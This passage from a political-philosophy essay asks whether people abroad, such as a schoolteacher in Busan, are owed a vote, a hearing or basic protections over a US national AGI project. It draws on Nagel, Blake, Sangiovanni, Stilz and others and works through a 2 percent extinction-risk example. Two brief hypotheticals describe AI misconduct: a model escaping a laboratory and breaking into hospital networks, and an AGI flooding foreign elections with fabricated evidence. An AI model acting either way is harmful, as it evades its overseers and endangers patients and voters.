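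Nagel's view gives her more protection than this suggests. He says that a policy toward outsiders must respect their "prepolitical human rights" (p. 130), the rights people have before they belong to any state. An official could often show that a tariff passes this test, but people disagree about whether an AGI project does, since the worry is that it will kill outsiders. Miklosi notices that Nagel wavers between saying that outsiders are owed no justification and saying that respect for their basic rights is justification enough. If the second is right, officials owe the teacher an honest account of why she will be safe. That would give her a claim to be informed and, if she may dispute the account and get an answer, a claim to be heard.

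Nagel also accepts that people have a duty to leave the state of nature, meaning life without government, and to create institutions that protect basic rights (p. 133, as Miklosi reads him). He denies that they have a similar duty to create institutions that would make foreigners their equals. Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, thinks these positions are inconsistent, and that Nagel's reasons for leaving the state of nature also support a global authority. We can apply Nagel's view to AGI without settling that dispute, because staying alive is a basic right, not a matter of equal shares. If a common international body were the only way to stop a national project from killing people abroad, his reasoning would support a duty to create one. Such a body could inspect laboratories without giving foreigners a vote.

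Here, Hobbes's worry about assurance supports the statist. If the United States slowed its project for foreigners' sake, it could not be sure that China would do the same, and the teacher might end up no safer. This is a serious argument against holding back alone, but a much weaker one against listening to foreigners, which the United States could do whatever China did.

### The ruler who claims no authority

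Because Nagel ties justice to what a government claims, a government seems able to avoid the demands of justice by claiming less. A. J. Julius made this objection in "Nagel's Atlas" (2006). On Nagel's premises, a ruler who asked for his subjects' allegiance would owe them equality, but a harsher ruler who governed by fear alone and never claimed to act in their name would not. Abizadeh makes the same objection and calls Nagel's condition perverse, because under it, the closer a tyranny comes to slavery, the less anyone can criticise it as unjust.

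Nagel had considered colonial rule, which looks like a case of this kind. In a footnote he answers that a colonial power claiming political authority "purports not to rule by force alone" (p. 129). It expects the colonised to uphold its laws and presents those laws as serving their interests, so in a broad sense it rules in their name. Walton doubts that every colonial power claimed this much. He also imagines Country M, whose tyrant keeps the people in serfdom, lets them starve while he builds monuments to himself, and never suggests that they have a duty to obey him. Few people would deny that Country M is unjust. Nagel could stretch the idea of ruling in people's name to cover Country M, but Abizadeh points out that a condition met by every case of coercion would add nothing to the requirement of coercion.

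Walton thinks Julius misreads Nagel on one point, by giving weight to whether citizens accept the law when, on Nagel's view, only the ruler's own claim matters. The correction doesn't help Nagel much, since the tyrant of Country M makes no such claim.

A better defence is that such tyrants hardly exist. North Korea calls itself a democratic people's republic, holds elections and punishes disloyalty as treason, so its government claims its people's allegiance at least as insistently as South Korea's does. A ruler who claimed no allegiance would simply be holding people captive. Nagel could still condemn him for enslaving and starving them, because those acts violate rights that everyone has. Nagel could not add that the ruler had failed to share the country's wealth fairly, but that complaint would probably be less urgent to the people he enslaved.

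That defence works better for Nagel's argument about equality than for the extended argument about a say. A conqueror might keep everyone safe and fed, leave their bodies and beliefs alone, and make every decision himself without claiming any right to do so. His subjects' main remaining complaint would be that they have no say. Under the extra premise, that complaint would fail because he never claimed to act in their name.

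An American project could take a similar attitude to foreigners. The officials of Trump's Super Intelligence Force could truthfully tell the teacher that they claim no authority over her. It is hard to see why that should deny her a hearing if the project endangers her anyway. On this view, she also wouldn't gain standing if the project promised AGI for the benefit of all humanity. *A Public Conception of Political Authority* distinguishes acting "in our name" from acting "for us", and a promise of benefits is only a promise to act for her.

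Julius also rejected the idea that justice must apply either in full or not at all. *Nagel's Atlas*, a blog post by Harry (2005), recommended a draft of Julius's paper, and the philosopher Chris Bertram explains the point in a comment there. On Nagel's view, Bertram writes, global justice would begin on the first morning of a world state and not apply at all before then. Julius lets the demands of justice grow as people cooperate more across borders. Nagel doubted that anyone could work out a theory in which collective responsibility comes in degrees (p. 141). Nagel may be right about wealth, where it is hard to say what half a duty of equality would require. Influence is easier to divide, because a hearing gives someone part of what a vote would give them.

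### Foreigners at the border

Immigration law is a harder case for Nagel in one way, because the state plainly uses force against foreigners. He doesn't deny this, but says that governments enforce immigration laws against outsiders without asking them to accept or uphold those laws. He concludes, "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required" (p. 130). In his view, immigration laws, like other policies toward outsiders, need only respect their basic rights.

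Abizadeh replies that border controls shape people's lives profoundly, which is why so many sell everything they own and risk death to cross them. In his view, telling these people they have no claim because the force wasn't used in their name only makes their treatment worse. In *Coercion and the Limits of Justice. Considerations on Nagel and Blake*, Blanco Brotons (2020) goes further, doubting that coercion is the right test for separating what people owe inside a state from what they owe beyond it.

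Miklosi disputes Nagel's claim that states ask nothing of outsiders. Governments claim a *right* to control their borders and recognise each other's right to do so. They call someone who crosses without permission a lawbreaker, which they would hardly call someone who had merely outrun a stronger opponent. So they do expect foreigners to respect the border as a duty, and Nagel thinks such demands call for justification.

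Nagel's best answer is that respecting a rule does not make someone its author. People ought to stay out of a neighbour's garden, but this doesn't make them responsible for what the neighbour plants or give them a say in it. Likewise, a would-be migrant has to keep out, and nobody expects her to pay the guards or answer for the policy. But neighbours who dislike property law can try to change it through a legislature they share. A migrant shares no legislature with the people who turn her away, so they owe her at least some defence of the system that gives them the right to do it. Miklosi asks for little more than this, since he thinks people everywhere are owed a justification for the worldwide system of border control, though not necessarily for each country's policy.

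The teacher differs from the migrant because no American official gives her orders or stops her at a gate. Statists who base their case on coercion, as Blake does, or on what fellow citizens provide for one another, as Andrea Sangiovanni does, could say her claim is weaker than the migrant's. But the United States still expects her and her government to leave the project alone. If South Korea sabotaged an American data centre to protect its people, Washington would treat this as an attack on its rights, not just a setback.

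Miklosi's argument about borders then also applies to her. If Koreans have a duty not to interfere, somebody owes them a justification for a system that lets each country build dangerous technology on its own territory and forbids everyone else to stop it. They are owed this by governments in general, including her own. Their claim therefore supports international rules for such projects, and a hearing for the people who would have to live with those rules, better than it supports giving Koreans a vote in Washington.

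## Other arguments for reserving a say to members

People who reject Nagel's idea of joint authorship can still be statists. Some philosophers would reserve a say to members because states force their own people to obey, and others because citizens keep the state running for one another. A third group appeals to the value of a people governing itself. The American legal scholar Jack Goldsmith treats elected officials as agents of their voters, who have no mandate to spend the voters' money or risk their safety for anyone else.

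None of these arguments was about AI. Like Nagel's, the arguments about coercion and reciprocity concern economic shares, so they bear on a say over an AGI project only with an added premise linking those shares to control.

### Coercion

Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) begins with a problem for liberals. They hold that all human beings matter equally, yet they apply their principles inside territorial states, whose borders often separate rich people from poor ones. He answers that a state can owe more to the people it coerces than to everyone else, even under a single principle applied impartially.

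The principle protects autonomy, which for Blake means having some control over one's own life. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, explains that on Blake's account this requires the mental capacity to judge and choose, a decent range of options, and freedom from other people's domination. Coercion threatens autonomy because it removes options and subjects one person to another's will. As Abizadeh reconstructs the argument, a state must therefore either justify coercing someone or stop. Stopping would make matters worse, since without enforced law nobody could count on keeping a home or a wage long enough to plan around it. So the state must justify its coercion to each person it coerces. Property, contract and tax law determine who ends up with what, and Blake thinks a state can justify enforcing them only if the worst-off people could not do better under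 any other system. The state doesn't enforce these laws on foreigners, so it has nothing comparable to justify to them.

Foreigners still have claims, though weaker ones. Blake thinks everyone should have enough for a minimally autonomous life. Sangiovanni reports that Blake argues in *Justice and Foreign Policy* that this gives liberal states reason to support democracy abroad and not to undermine it where it exists. On this view, an American AGI that flooded South Korean elections with fabricated evidence would wrong the teacher in Busan, even if no American official ever gave her an order.

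To reach a conclusion about control, a statist has to add that people who live under coercion should have a say in it. That is a smaller step than it may seem. *On the surprising implications of coercion theory* argues that coercion may call for political equality rather than equal shares. If autonomy requires enforced law, that may fully justify the coercion, so redistribution isn't needed to justify it. If the coercion isn't fully justified in this way, a fairer share of the money won't make people any less subject to someone else's will, but an equal part in making the law might.

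The extended argument applies easily to an AGI project. Congress could tax Americans to pay for it, take their land for data centres and jail those who leaked its secrets. It could do none of this to a teacher in Busan, so under this argument Americans would have votes and she would not.

Abizadeh's objection about borders applies to Blake as well as to Nagel. Blake answers that coercion at the border is of a different kind and needs a different justification. Abizadeh asks what the difference is. Border controls also shape people's life chances, as the risks migrants take to get in show. If the difference were that only domestic coercion follows the rule of law, a state could escape its duties by coercing foreigners lawlessly. Blake also points to the special role of private law in regulating production and trade, but border controls regulate those too, by determining who may work where.

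A modest version of Blake's answer is still defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a state that makes a citizen buy health insurance, one that stops a foreigner at the border and one that uses paramilitaries to topple an unfriendly regime, and raises the question of whether all three call for the same response. They probably don't. A migrant can demand reasons for the policy that keeps her out without gaining a vote on health insurance. Likewise, if Washington ordered South Korean chipmakers to stop selling to China and punished those that refused, the chipmakers would have a claim to a hearing about that order, but perhaps not about how American engineers test their models.

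Some pressure comes as a conditional offer rather than an order. If American AI ran South Korea's hospitals, for example, Washington might offer to keep supplying it only if American forces could use more Korean bases. Sangiovanni discusses a similar bargain, over trade, to show how Blake would classify it. For Blake, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the weaker party worse off than it morally ought to be, so this one would coerce South Korea only if the United States already had a duty to keep supplying the AI. This test suits Blake because it excludes much hard bargaining, but it creates a problem for his account of domestic law. A murderer whom the state jails after a fair trial is no worse off than he ought to be, so the state hasn't coerced him, even though criminal law is Blake's main example of state coercion. If Blake widens the definition to cover the murderer, it will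 also cover more of what powerful countries do to weaker ones.

Blake's critics also doubt that a concern for autonomy supports his conclusion. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, shares that concern but thinks that egalitarian principles apply worldwide. One reason to agree with Caney is that if AGI destroyed the teacher's profession, she would lose options as surely as if a law had banned her from teaching. Blake can answer that coercion is worse than a loss of options because it puts a person under someone else's will. A flood can ruin a farmer without putting him under anyone's will. But the teacher's loss would be only partly like the farmer's, because people would decide whether to build and release the AGI.

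### A state without police

Sangiovanni raises a more damaging objection by asking what would change if a state could no longer coerce anyone. In a 2007 article he imagined a just state in which a terrorist attack disables, for several years, the police, the army and anything that might replace them. Crime rises and people obey the law somewhat less, but the attack has brought them together, and everyone knows that most people will keep to the rules. The legislature still meets, people still sign contracts and draw up wills, and arbitrators still settle disputes.

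Some rich citizens then propose to abolish steeply progressive taxes. They argue, on Blake's own principle, that the state had to treat people as equals only because it coerced them, and it no longer coerces anyone. They aren't worried that others will cheat. Sangiovanni thinks their argument is plainly wrong. Everybody is still doing what they did before the attack, so the poor have the same claim as before. He thinks they would keep that claim even if they could move to another country and do no worse there than under the rich group's plan, so the rich couldn't tell them to accept the plan or leave.

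Blake replies that such a society is very unlikely. Sangiovanni finds this weak, because Blake's own book relies on sixteen invented cases about countries called Borduria and Sylvania, and because most people already obey the law for reasons other than fear of the police. Blake's second, better reply is that the disarmed state still threatens its citizens, because anyone who breaks the law may lose its protection and return to the state of nature. Sangiovanni then removes that threat by supposing that people who don't pay will keep every right and privilege of citizenship, and holds that the rich still ought to pay.

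A defender of Blake might argue that the neighbours' disapproval is coercive. But Sangiovanni argues that proportionate pressure to do what one ought to do anyway doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. To call the disapproval coercive, the defender would first have to show that the rich no longer owe the tax, which is the point in dispute.

The story of the disarmed state applies at least as well to votes as to taxes. Few people would think that citizens lose their right to elect the legislature when the police lose their guns. If they keep that right, coercion isn't necessary for a say, and a statist can't exclude the teacher merely because no American official coerces her. But the story doesn't show that she has a claim. The people in the disarmed state still share taxes, courts and a legislature, and Sangiovanni thinks their claims on each other are special because of what they do for one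 another through these institutions.

### Reciprocity

His own view is that people who together provide a society's basic goods owe each other equality in return. His examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are protection from physical attack and a stable system of property rights. Without these goods, nobody could form a plan of life and act on it. A successful surgeon's income depends partly on millions of other people who respected property, paid taxes and obeyed the courts. Without them she could not have trained, bought a house or collected a fee, yet many of them got far less out of the arrangement than she did.

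*Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* (Heaney 2016) shows that people don't have to do much to have a claim to a more equal share. In Sangiovanni's example of a "nightwatchman" state, which provides only courts, police and an army, rich citizens would still owe the poor a more equal share because the poor uphold the laws under which the rich got rich. Disabled people who pay taxes and obey the law have the same claim, even where inaccessible buildings and inflexible working hours shut them out of much of social life. Contributing a little more than others doesn't earn anyone a larger share.

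Sangiovanni doesn't think humanity as a whole cooperates in this way. International institutions lack the money, laws and officials to sustain a society without relying on states. Claims weaken as cooperation decreases, so Heaney places members of a regional body such as the European Union somewhere between compatriots and strangers.

A statist about AGI could add that the people who keep an institution going should share in directing it. Americans would pay for the project and help protect it by obeying the laws on property and trade secrets. This would give them a say but not the teacher, who does neither. This added premise is weaker than the one that links coercion to a say. A dairy that supplies a cooperative shop for years helps keep it open, but it gets paid, and only the members vote. Reciprocity calls for a fair return, which can be money. If that is all it requires, the argument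 doesn't explain why Americans themselves should have votes.

Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but denies that it applies only to compatriots. He imagines Alan, who lives in a rich country, and Bernardo, who works for very little pay in a mine that Alan owns in a poor country. The mine's profits pay for Alan's plans, and taxes on those profits help provide the basic goods of Alan's country. Heaney concludes that Bernardo helps to sustain those goods, much as poor citizens do in the nightwatchman state, and gets no fair return. According to figures he cites from the economist Thomas Piketty, non-Africans own about 20 percent of Africa's capital and perhaps half of its manufacturing capital. Democratic governments do something similar when they buy oil or minerals from dictatorships to provide for their own citizens.

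Heaney argues that Alan's relationship with Bernardo is not purely economic, because Alan also affects politics in Bernardo's country. He profits from its weak safety and wage laws and adds to a scramble for resources that keeps its institutions weak. The fact that Bernardo is paid for his work does little to show that Alan owes him nothing more, since poor people in the nightwatchman state get wages too, and Sangiovanni still thinks the rich owe them more.

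A better reply is that poor citizens uphold the legal order, while Bernardo only adds to the income of someone who lives under it. Heaney connects Bernardo to that order through Alan's taxes, but by that standard anyone who buys a ticket to an American film helps to sustain American courts. Heaney also doesn't argue that Bernardo should vote in Alan's country. He argues that Alan owes equality to Bernardo and others like him, and that governments should tax Alan's foreign investment to pay for it.

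AGI could also weaken the reciprocity argument for Americans' own claims. If machines took over most work, including that of soldiers and tax inspectors, many Americans would contribute to their state's basic goods only by obeying its laws. Sangiovanni counts obedience as a contribution, so they would keep their claims. But the argument would then depend almost entirely on obedience, and it would be hard to distinguish reciprocity from simply living under a government.

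### Self-determination

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked what principles the representatives of peoples would accept if they didn't know how large, rich or powerful their own people was. A people, in his sense, is a political community with its own territory and government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the eight principles he arrived at. Peoples are independent, and are equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They must keep their treaties, stay out of each other's affairs, go to war only in self-defence, observe limits on how they fight, honour human rights, and help peoples whose circumstances keep them from having a decent government.

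Rawls set no limit on inequality as such among well-governed peoples. He thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on its own choices about saving, education and population, and that making one people compensate another for the results would disrespect those choices. In his view, the duty to help therefore ends once every people can govern itself decently.

Under these principles, the South Korean government would speak for the teacher. South Korea would have an equal voice in any AGI treaty that bound it, but a project that Americans carried out alone would be their own affair so long as it respected human rights. But Rawls's reason for tolerating inequality fits AGI badly, because South Koreans can choose how much to save but not whether an American machine puts them out of work or kills them. Rawls also accepted that inequality becomes unjust if it stops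 peoples from dealing with each other as equals. A large enough lead in AI would probably have that effect, and a project able to rule other countries would directly threaten their self-determination.

Rawls would also accept some undemocratic peoples as full members of international society if their governments consult them, so some people may become poor because of policies they had no part in choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls turned a good case for tolerating different beliefs within a liberal society into a bad case for tolerating illiberal governments. If an American project were building AGI, a person under such a government would have no vote in Washington and little influence over the officials who negotiated for her. Rawls can reply that he was telling democracies not to pressure other societies into changing, and never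 called those societies ideal. That is a fair reason not to pressure her government, but it doesn't explain why the project should refuse to hear her directly, since hearing her wouldn't force her government to do anything.

The British philosopher David Miller argues in "Democracy's Domain" (2009) that if democracy means reasoning together, and not just counting preferences, voters need to care about one another's interests, trust one another, share some ethical principles and expect to go on deciding together. (He also rejects the view that foreigners have a right to take part in deciding border policy, a view Abizadeh (2010) defends against him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*.) Nations can meet Miller's conditions, at least roughly, but the world's population doesn't. A global referendum on AGI would do especially badly, because the losers couldn't count on winning the next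 vote, and there might not be a next vote if the project went wrong.

Miller's critics can answer that trust often comes after shared institutions. Stilz, who is skeptical of global democracy, agrees that a people forms only when its members cooperate through institutions and come to value doing so. But this usually takes a long time, and AGI may arrive sooner. Miller's conditions also matter much less for a hearing than for a vote. Even if neither side trusts the other very much, a Korean engineer can explain to an American panel why a safeguard would fail in Korean hospitals.

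Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) attacks the cosmopolitan argument more directly. She extends the lesson of Nozick's story of the four suitors from individuals to groups. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, a decision that mattered a great deal to them. If they could vote on admissions, they would outnumber the students and faculty and probably vote themselves in. When the Navajo Nation decides whether its elementary schools should teach in English or Navajo, the choice affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but Stilz thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone. She concludes that who should decide depends on an account of people's rights to run their own affairs, not on the all-affected principle.

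She also denies that voting gives people control over their own lives, as many cosmopolitans hope it will. A diner who orders her own meal controls what she eats, but she loses that control if her friends put her order to a vote, even if she votes too. In a worldwide election the teacher would share power with billions of strangers. South Koreans are about 0.6 percent of the world's population, so they would lose whenever most other people's interests conflicted with theirs.

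Stilz thinks people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a political enterprise and to how it makes decisions. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she preferred. A bare majority can't supply this commitment. She imagines that in 1945 the United States held a referendum on annexing its zone of occupied Germany, with equal votes for Americans and Germans. Americans would easily win, but Stilz thinks the annexation would still be illegitimate. Her reasoning would give Americans an objection to a global vote on AGI, because the 96 percent of humanity who live elsewhere could order them to build it or forbid them to, under a procedure they had never accepted.

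One could object that Stilz's point about tiny votes applies to Americans too, since each has only one vote among well over a hundred million. Stilz accepts that voting alone doesn't make Americans self-determining. She thinks a people could govern itself even under a monarch, if it freely accepted him and had some way to change its constitution. In her terms, an American who hates the AGI project can still regard Congress as part of a shared enterprise they value, while the teacher can't, whatever she thinks of the project.

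Stilz's own limits on a people's right to decide pose a harder problem. The right doesn't cover decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights". Harvard's admissions and the Navajo schools stay within this limit, but a project that could kill people in Busan may not, so Americans can't assume that the decision is theirs alone. Stilz agrees that somebody has to regulate such decisions, but she prefers international courts or oversight bodies, perhaps with proportionate representation for non-Western states, to a global electorate.

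To explain why, she uses an example in which Peruvian factories pollute Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, the Peruvians could vote to keep polluting. Bolivians might do better with a commission that represented their interests and let them contest its rulings. With AGI, foreigners would instead be the huge majority, but the teacher would still depend on how well voters in other countries understood South Korea's problems.

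A right to object and get a ruling is the fourth rung on the ladder of claims, the lowest that counts as a say. Stilz doesn't count this right as democratic participation, because a benevolent monarch could offer his subjects as much. So she disagrees with cosmopolitans much more about votes than about hearings. Even on votes, she leaves open whether treating people as equals might require a global democracy. She also thinks that peoples can have a duty to form global institutions when basic justice depends on their cooperation, as it does with climate change. If no country could make AGI safe for everyone by itself, her argument would support a similar duty for AGI.

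### Agency

Goldsmith's "Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty" (2003) argues that strong cosmopolitan duties fit badly with liberal democracy. Voters elect a government to look after their interests, and it spends their money and sometimes risks their lives. Most voters will accept only modest sacrifices for strangers abroad, so officials who go much further lack a mandate, and voters can remove them. Citizens who want to do more for foreigners remain free to do it themselves.

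On this reasoning, an American official who delayed the AGI project for a year to meet South Korean objections, while China kept working, would be risking Americans' security without their authorisation. The argument has much less force against giving foreigners a hearing, which would require voters to give up very little. Voters could also authorise much more than a hearing, including a treaty that gave other countries a veto. Foreigners' influence would then depend on American goodwill, so they would not be entitled to that influence.

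The trouble with this argument is that people can't authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. A lawyer may refuse to give a client's money to charity unless the client agrees, but he may not burn down a witness's house to benefit the client. If Americans have no right to put Koreans in unreasonable danger, they can't give their government a mandate to do it.

A defender of Goldsmith can accept this. He argued against a duty to pursue cosmopolitan aims at voters' expense, and the duty not to harm people is more basic. Precautions also come at voters' expense, but that doesn't make them gifts to foreigners, just as nobody thinks of a filter that a factory owner has to install as a gift to the people downstream. If keeping the danger reasonable requires a slower project, officials need no special mandate to slow it down.

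The argument is stronger against giving foreigners a vote. Officials can be required to keep foreigners safe and still take instructions only from American voters, as a lawyer takes instructions only from a client.

### If foreigners help to build it

Suppose factories in South Korea make the project's chips, and the project trains its models on text from Korean websites, including the teacher's lesson plans, and pays contractors in Busan to correct the models' answers. Foreigners would then help to build AGI as well as bear its risks. This contribution counts differently under the four arguments.

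| Argument | Who should have a say | Does supplying chips, data or labour change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | People whom the US government coerces | No, unless it also coerces the suppliers |
| Reciprocity | People who sustain the state's basic goods | Possibly |
| Self-determination | Members of the people that runs the project | No, unless the two peoples run it together |
| Agency | The voters for whom officials act | No |

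According to the agency argument, South Korean suppliers are just the other party to a contract. They can demand what the contract promises and bargain for better terms, but officials answer only to American voters.

Sales don't create a shared political enterprise either, and neither does copying a teacher's lesson plans from a website. The two countries could create one by founding a joint project with common rules that people in both came to value. Stilz's reasoning would then favour giving both a part in it, and over the years they might build the trust that Miller thinks voters need.

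Under the coercion argument, people's claim to a say depends on where they live and who gives them orders. The contractor in Busan lives under Korean law, and her work gives her no claim on Washington. If she moved to California and did the same job, American law would coerce her, and she would have a claim to a say even before she became a citizen. The chipmakers would gain a more limited claim if Washington controlled their sales by threatening to punish them.

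The reciprocity argument is the only one on which the supplies themselves might be enough, and this would depend on what the AGI did. If it only made money for American companies, Koreans would be in Bernardo's position, and Sangiovanni could say that they added to some Americans' income without sustaining the American state. If it ran America's air defences and courts, Korean chips would help provide the goods on which his argument rests. Data and labour would count in the same way if the system couldn't work without them. Payment for these supplies wouldn't settle the matter, for the same reason that Bernardo's wage didn't. The teacher might qualify even apart from her lesson plans, since Sangiovanni counts paying taxes and obeying the law as contributions, and hers help maintain the country in which the factories operate.

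But this would be a strange way to distribute influence over a dangerous technology. A farmer in Chad who supplied nothing would have as much to lose as the teacher but would get no say. And the United States would no longer owe South Koreans a say if it built its own chip factories, even though the project would be just as dangerous to them as before.

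## What foreigners are owed if they have no vote

Statists who would deny the schoolteacher in Busan a vote still think there are limits on what Americans may do to her. In *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of his essay on global justice, Nagel (2015) describes a minimum that every person can claim from every other, whatever states they live in. This minimum includes prepolitical rights, such as bodily integrity, free speech and freedom of worship, which limit what any person or group may do to any other. A state can ask others to leave it alone only if it doesn't harm them.

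This minimum doesn't include a vote. Nagel's essay is mostly about wealth, but he also lists political equality and democratic government among the things people can claim only from their own state. His idea of joint authorship is still compatible with giving foreigners a hearing.

The minimum itself has a simpler basis in people's ability to put themselves in one another's place. Anyone who does so can see why others need protection from violence, slavery and coercion, and rescue when their lives are in immediate danger. These interests are vital, and respecting them usually requires little sacrifice, though occasionally it requires a person to give up her life, since she may not kill an innocent stranger even to save herself. Nagel thinks people have good reason to accept that small chance of a terrible sacrifice in return for secure protection against being killed. Each person has this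 protection as a status, so nobody can cancel it by showing that others would gain more than that person would lose.

Nagel also disagrees with Rawls about who holds these claims. Rawls derived the limits on foreign policy from the equality of peoples, while Nagel derives them from the human rights of individuals. On Nagel's view, Americans would owe it to the teacher herself, rather than to South Korea, not to harm her, and her government could not easily waive that duty in return for cheap access to American AI.

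### What the minimum would demand of an AGI project

Nagel was not writing about AI, so what follows is an inference from his account. The project would first have to limit the risk of killing people abroad. A right to life would protect nobody if others could impose any risk of death as long as they hoped no one would die. A man who fires a rifle through a stranger's house for fun wrongs the people inside even if he misses. The permitted risk can't be zero, but Nagel's way of defending rights suggests how to set it, by comparing what the protection is worth to each exposed person with what each restrained person would have to give up. By that test, Americans could probably expose the teacher to a remote chance of a power cut without asking her consent, but they could not expose her to a serious chance of death merely to get rich a year sooner.

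The duty of rescue requires warning foreigners of danger when the rescuer can do so without seriously sacrificing her own aims. International law has separate duties to notify and consult. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into hospital networks, the laboratory could alert Korean hospitals within minutes. Officials might object that an alert would reveal to China how far the project had got. That could be a serious sacrifice, but hospitals only need to know what to disconnect, and the laboratory can tell them without describing how the model works.

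A claim to help after an accident is harder to base on the duty of rescue alone. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that this is a distinct duty of justice, which arises from the direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. The duty therefore doesn't depend on shared citizenship, which helps the teacher, but officials in Washington would never encounter a patient in Busan. That would matter a good deal if the United States were a bystander, but an American project that caused the accident would be more like a driver who has run somebody over, who can't plead the same limits as a passer-by. Nagel accepts, in a footnote crediting the philosopher János Kis, that when a society has done damage that calls for compensation, all its members must contribute, whether or not they personally caused it. So Americans who had opposed the project would still have to help pay for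 the damage in Busan.

The rights against violence and coercion would also forbid using AGI against civilians, for example by crippling a city's water supply or threatening to. Nagel thinks that the rights of individuals can support the rules of just war, so these rights would protect people in enemy countries as well as allied ones. It is less clear whether they forbid switching off a service. Suppose Korean hospitals ran on American AI and the US government withdrew it during a trade dispute. Nobody would have attacked the patients, and a supplier doesn't normally have to keep supplying. But if officials knew that patients would die, the duty of rescue would at least require them to give the hospitals time to find a replacement.

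These demands fill in the lower three rungs of the ladder of claims, but they do very little about ordinary economic loss. Nagel says humanitarian duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, while justice concerns how people stand in relation to each other. If AGI took the teacher's job and made Americans ten times richer, she would have no humanitarian complaint until she was in severe need. South Korea's decline into dependence wouldn't justify a humanitarian complaint either, unless it threatened people's basic rights.

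### A 2 percent chance of killing everyone

Suppose officials can launch AGI now or spend another year making it safer, and launching now adds a 2 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected loss is 6.8 million lives if officials count only the 340 million people in the United States, and 164 million if they count all 8.2 billion people in the world.

Whether the choice of figure changes what officials should do depends on who gains from an early launch. Suppose waiting carries a 10 percent chance of a war that would kill 100 million Americans and nobody else, and launching now would prevent it. An early launch would then save 10 million American lives in expectation. Officials should launch if they count only Americans, since 10 million is more than 6.8 million, but wait if they count everyone, since 10 million is far less than 164 million. Counting foreigners' lives can therefore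 reverse the decision even if no foreigner votes or is surveyed.

This result doesn't depend on officials counting foreigners equally. Launching would come out ahead only if they valued a foreigner's life at less than about a fiftieth of an American's.

The numbers work this way because only Americans benefit from an early launch, while everyone shares the danger. If an early launch instead cured diseases everywhere at the same rate, counting foreigners would multiply both the gains and the losses by about 24 and would not change the decision. Counting foreigners could even favour speed. If an AGI would save 200 million people in poor countries from famine, launching it early would be worthwhile if all lives counted, but not if only American lives did. Giving weight to foreigners' interests therefore doesn't always favour caution, although it does if the main reason for haste is national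 advantage.

Nagel's view that governments need not give foreigners' interests equal consideration doesn't by itself free a statist to choose the smaller figure, because he is talking about policies, such as immigration rules, that already respect foreigners' basic rights. An American tourist isn't entitled to drive faster through Busan than through Boston just because the pedestrians are foreign. Governments may favour their own citizens when they share out money or decide whom to help first, but favouring them when deciding whom to put in danger is much harder to justify.

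Nagel probably wouldn't decide the case by adding up lives, because he thinks rights guarantee people a status and don't just maximise a total. In the example, the project itself would kill people if it had an accident, whereas an enemy would do the killing in a war. Someone who takes rights seriously may think Americans can't impose a 2 percent chance of death on billions of innocent people to stop an enemy from killing Americans, even if the totals favoured it. The statist minimum may therefore be stricter than adding up lives would suggest. It is also vague, since Nagel says a more exact account of it would need a complete moral theory, which he doesn't attempt.

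Another part of Nagel's philosophy bears directly on what national leaders should do about AI. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, uses Nagel's distinction between two kinds of reasons. A reason is agent-neutral if it can be stated without referring to the person who has it. For example, everyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. A reason is agent-relative if it depends on who someone is, as when a parent has a reason to feed her own child. Nagel thought that both kinds make legitimate demands and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them.

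According to Cibralic, American leaders face this tension over AI. Their office gives them special duties to protect Americans, but transformative AI also gives them a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk limits which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may give their own citizens priority only in choosing among those that remain, so they shouldn't weigh the two duties against each other.

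On this view, officials in the example would have to ask whether a 2 percent chance of killing everyone is permissible before they asked how many Americans an early launch would save. If it isn't permissible, saving 10 million lives wouldn't justify the launch. Officials who respected this limit would not be sacrificing Americans' safety for the sake of foreigners, since Americans would die in the same catastrophe. Cibralic's position therefore fits Goldsmith's view of officials as the voters' agents better than a general duty to serve humanity would.

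This approach is hard to apply when waiting also carries a catastrophic risk. If a careless rival would launch first and add a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting would cause 410 million deaths in expectation. A rule that excludes every strategy with a catastrophic risk might then exclude them all. Officials would presumably have to take the least dangerous option, which could be an early launch. But they would also have a strong reason to look for other options, such as an agreement with the rival that both will slow down.

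### What may be decided, and how

The 2 percent example is about the content of a decision, but cosmopolitans who appeal to the all-affected principle are mostly concerned with who makes it. The political theorist Joseph Carens distinguishes these two questions in his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024). He points out that a community can include everyone who ought to take part in a decision and still decide to do something wrong.

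Carens is not a statist, and he thinks a just world would have largely open borders. But he thinks the all-affected principle helps little with most questions about immigration, because the important ones are about what any government may do to migrants. He discusses a proposal to let rich countries admit more temporary workers by giving them fewer legal rights. One could argue that the workers should have a say in this bargain because they have a lot to gain and lose from it. Carens answers that "Some options should be off the table", even if the workers would agree to them. "Desperate people will agree to almost anything", he writes, and the Gulf states' treatment of migrants isn't acceptable just because the migrants go there voluntarily.

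If this is right, a worldwide vote wouldn't be enough to justify a reckless AGI project. People in a country with failing hospitals might well accept a 2 percent risk of extinction for the chance of a cure, but their votes would still expose everyone else to that risk. They would also be accepting it largely because they are poor, and richer countries could relieve their poverty in less dangerous ways. Carens compares such choices to a robber's offer of "your money or your life", which isn't fair just because the victim gets to choose.

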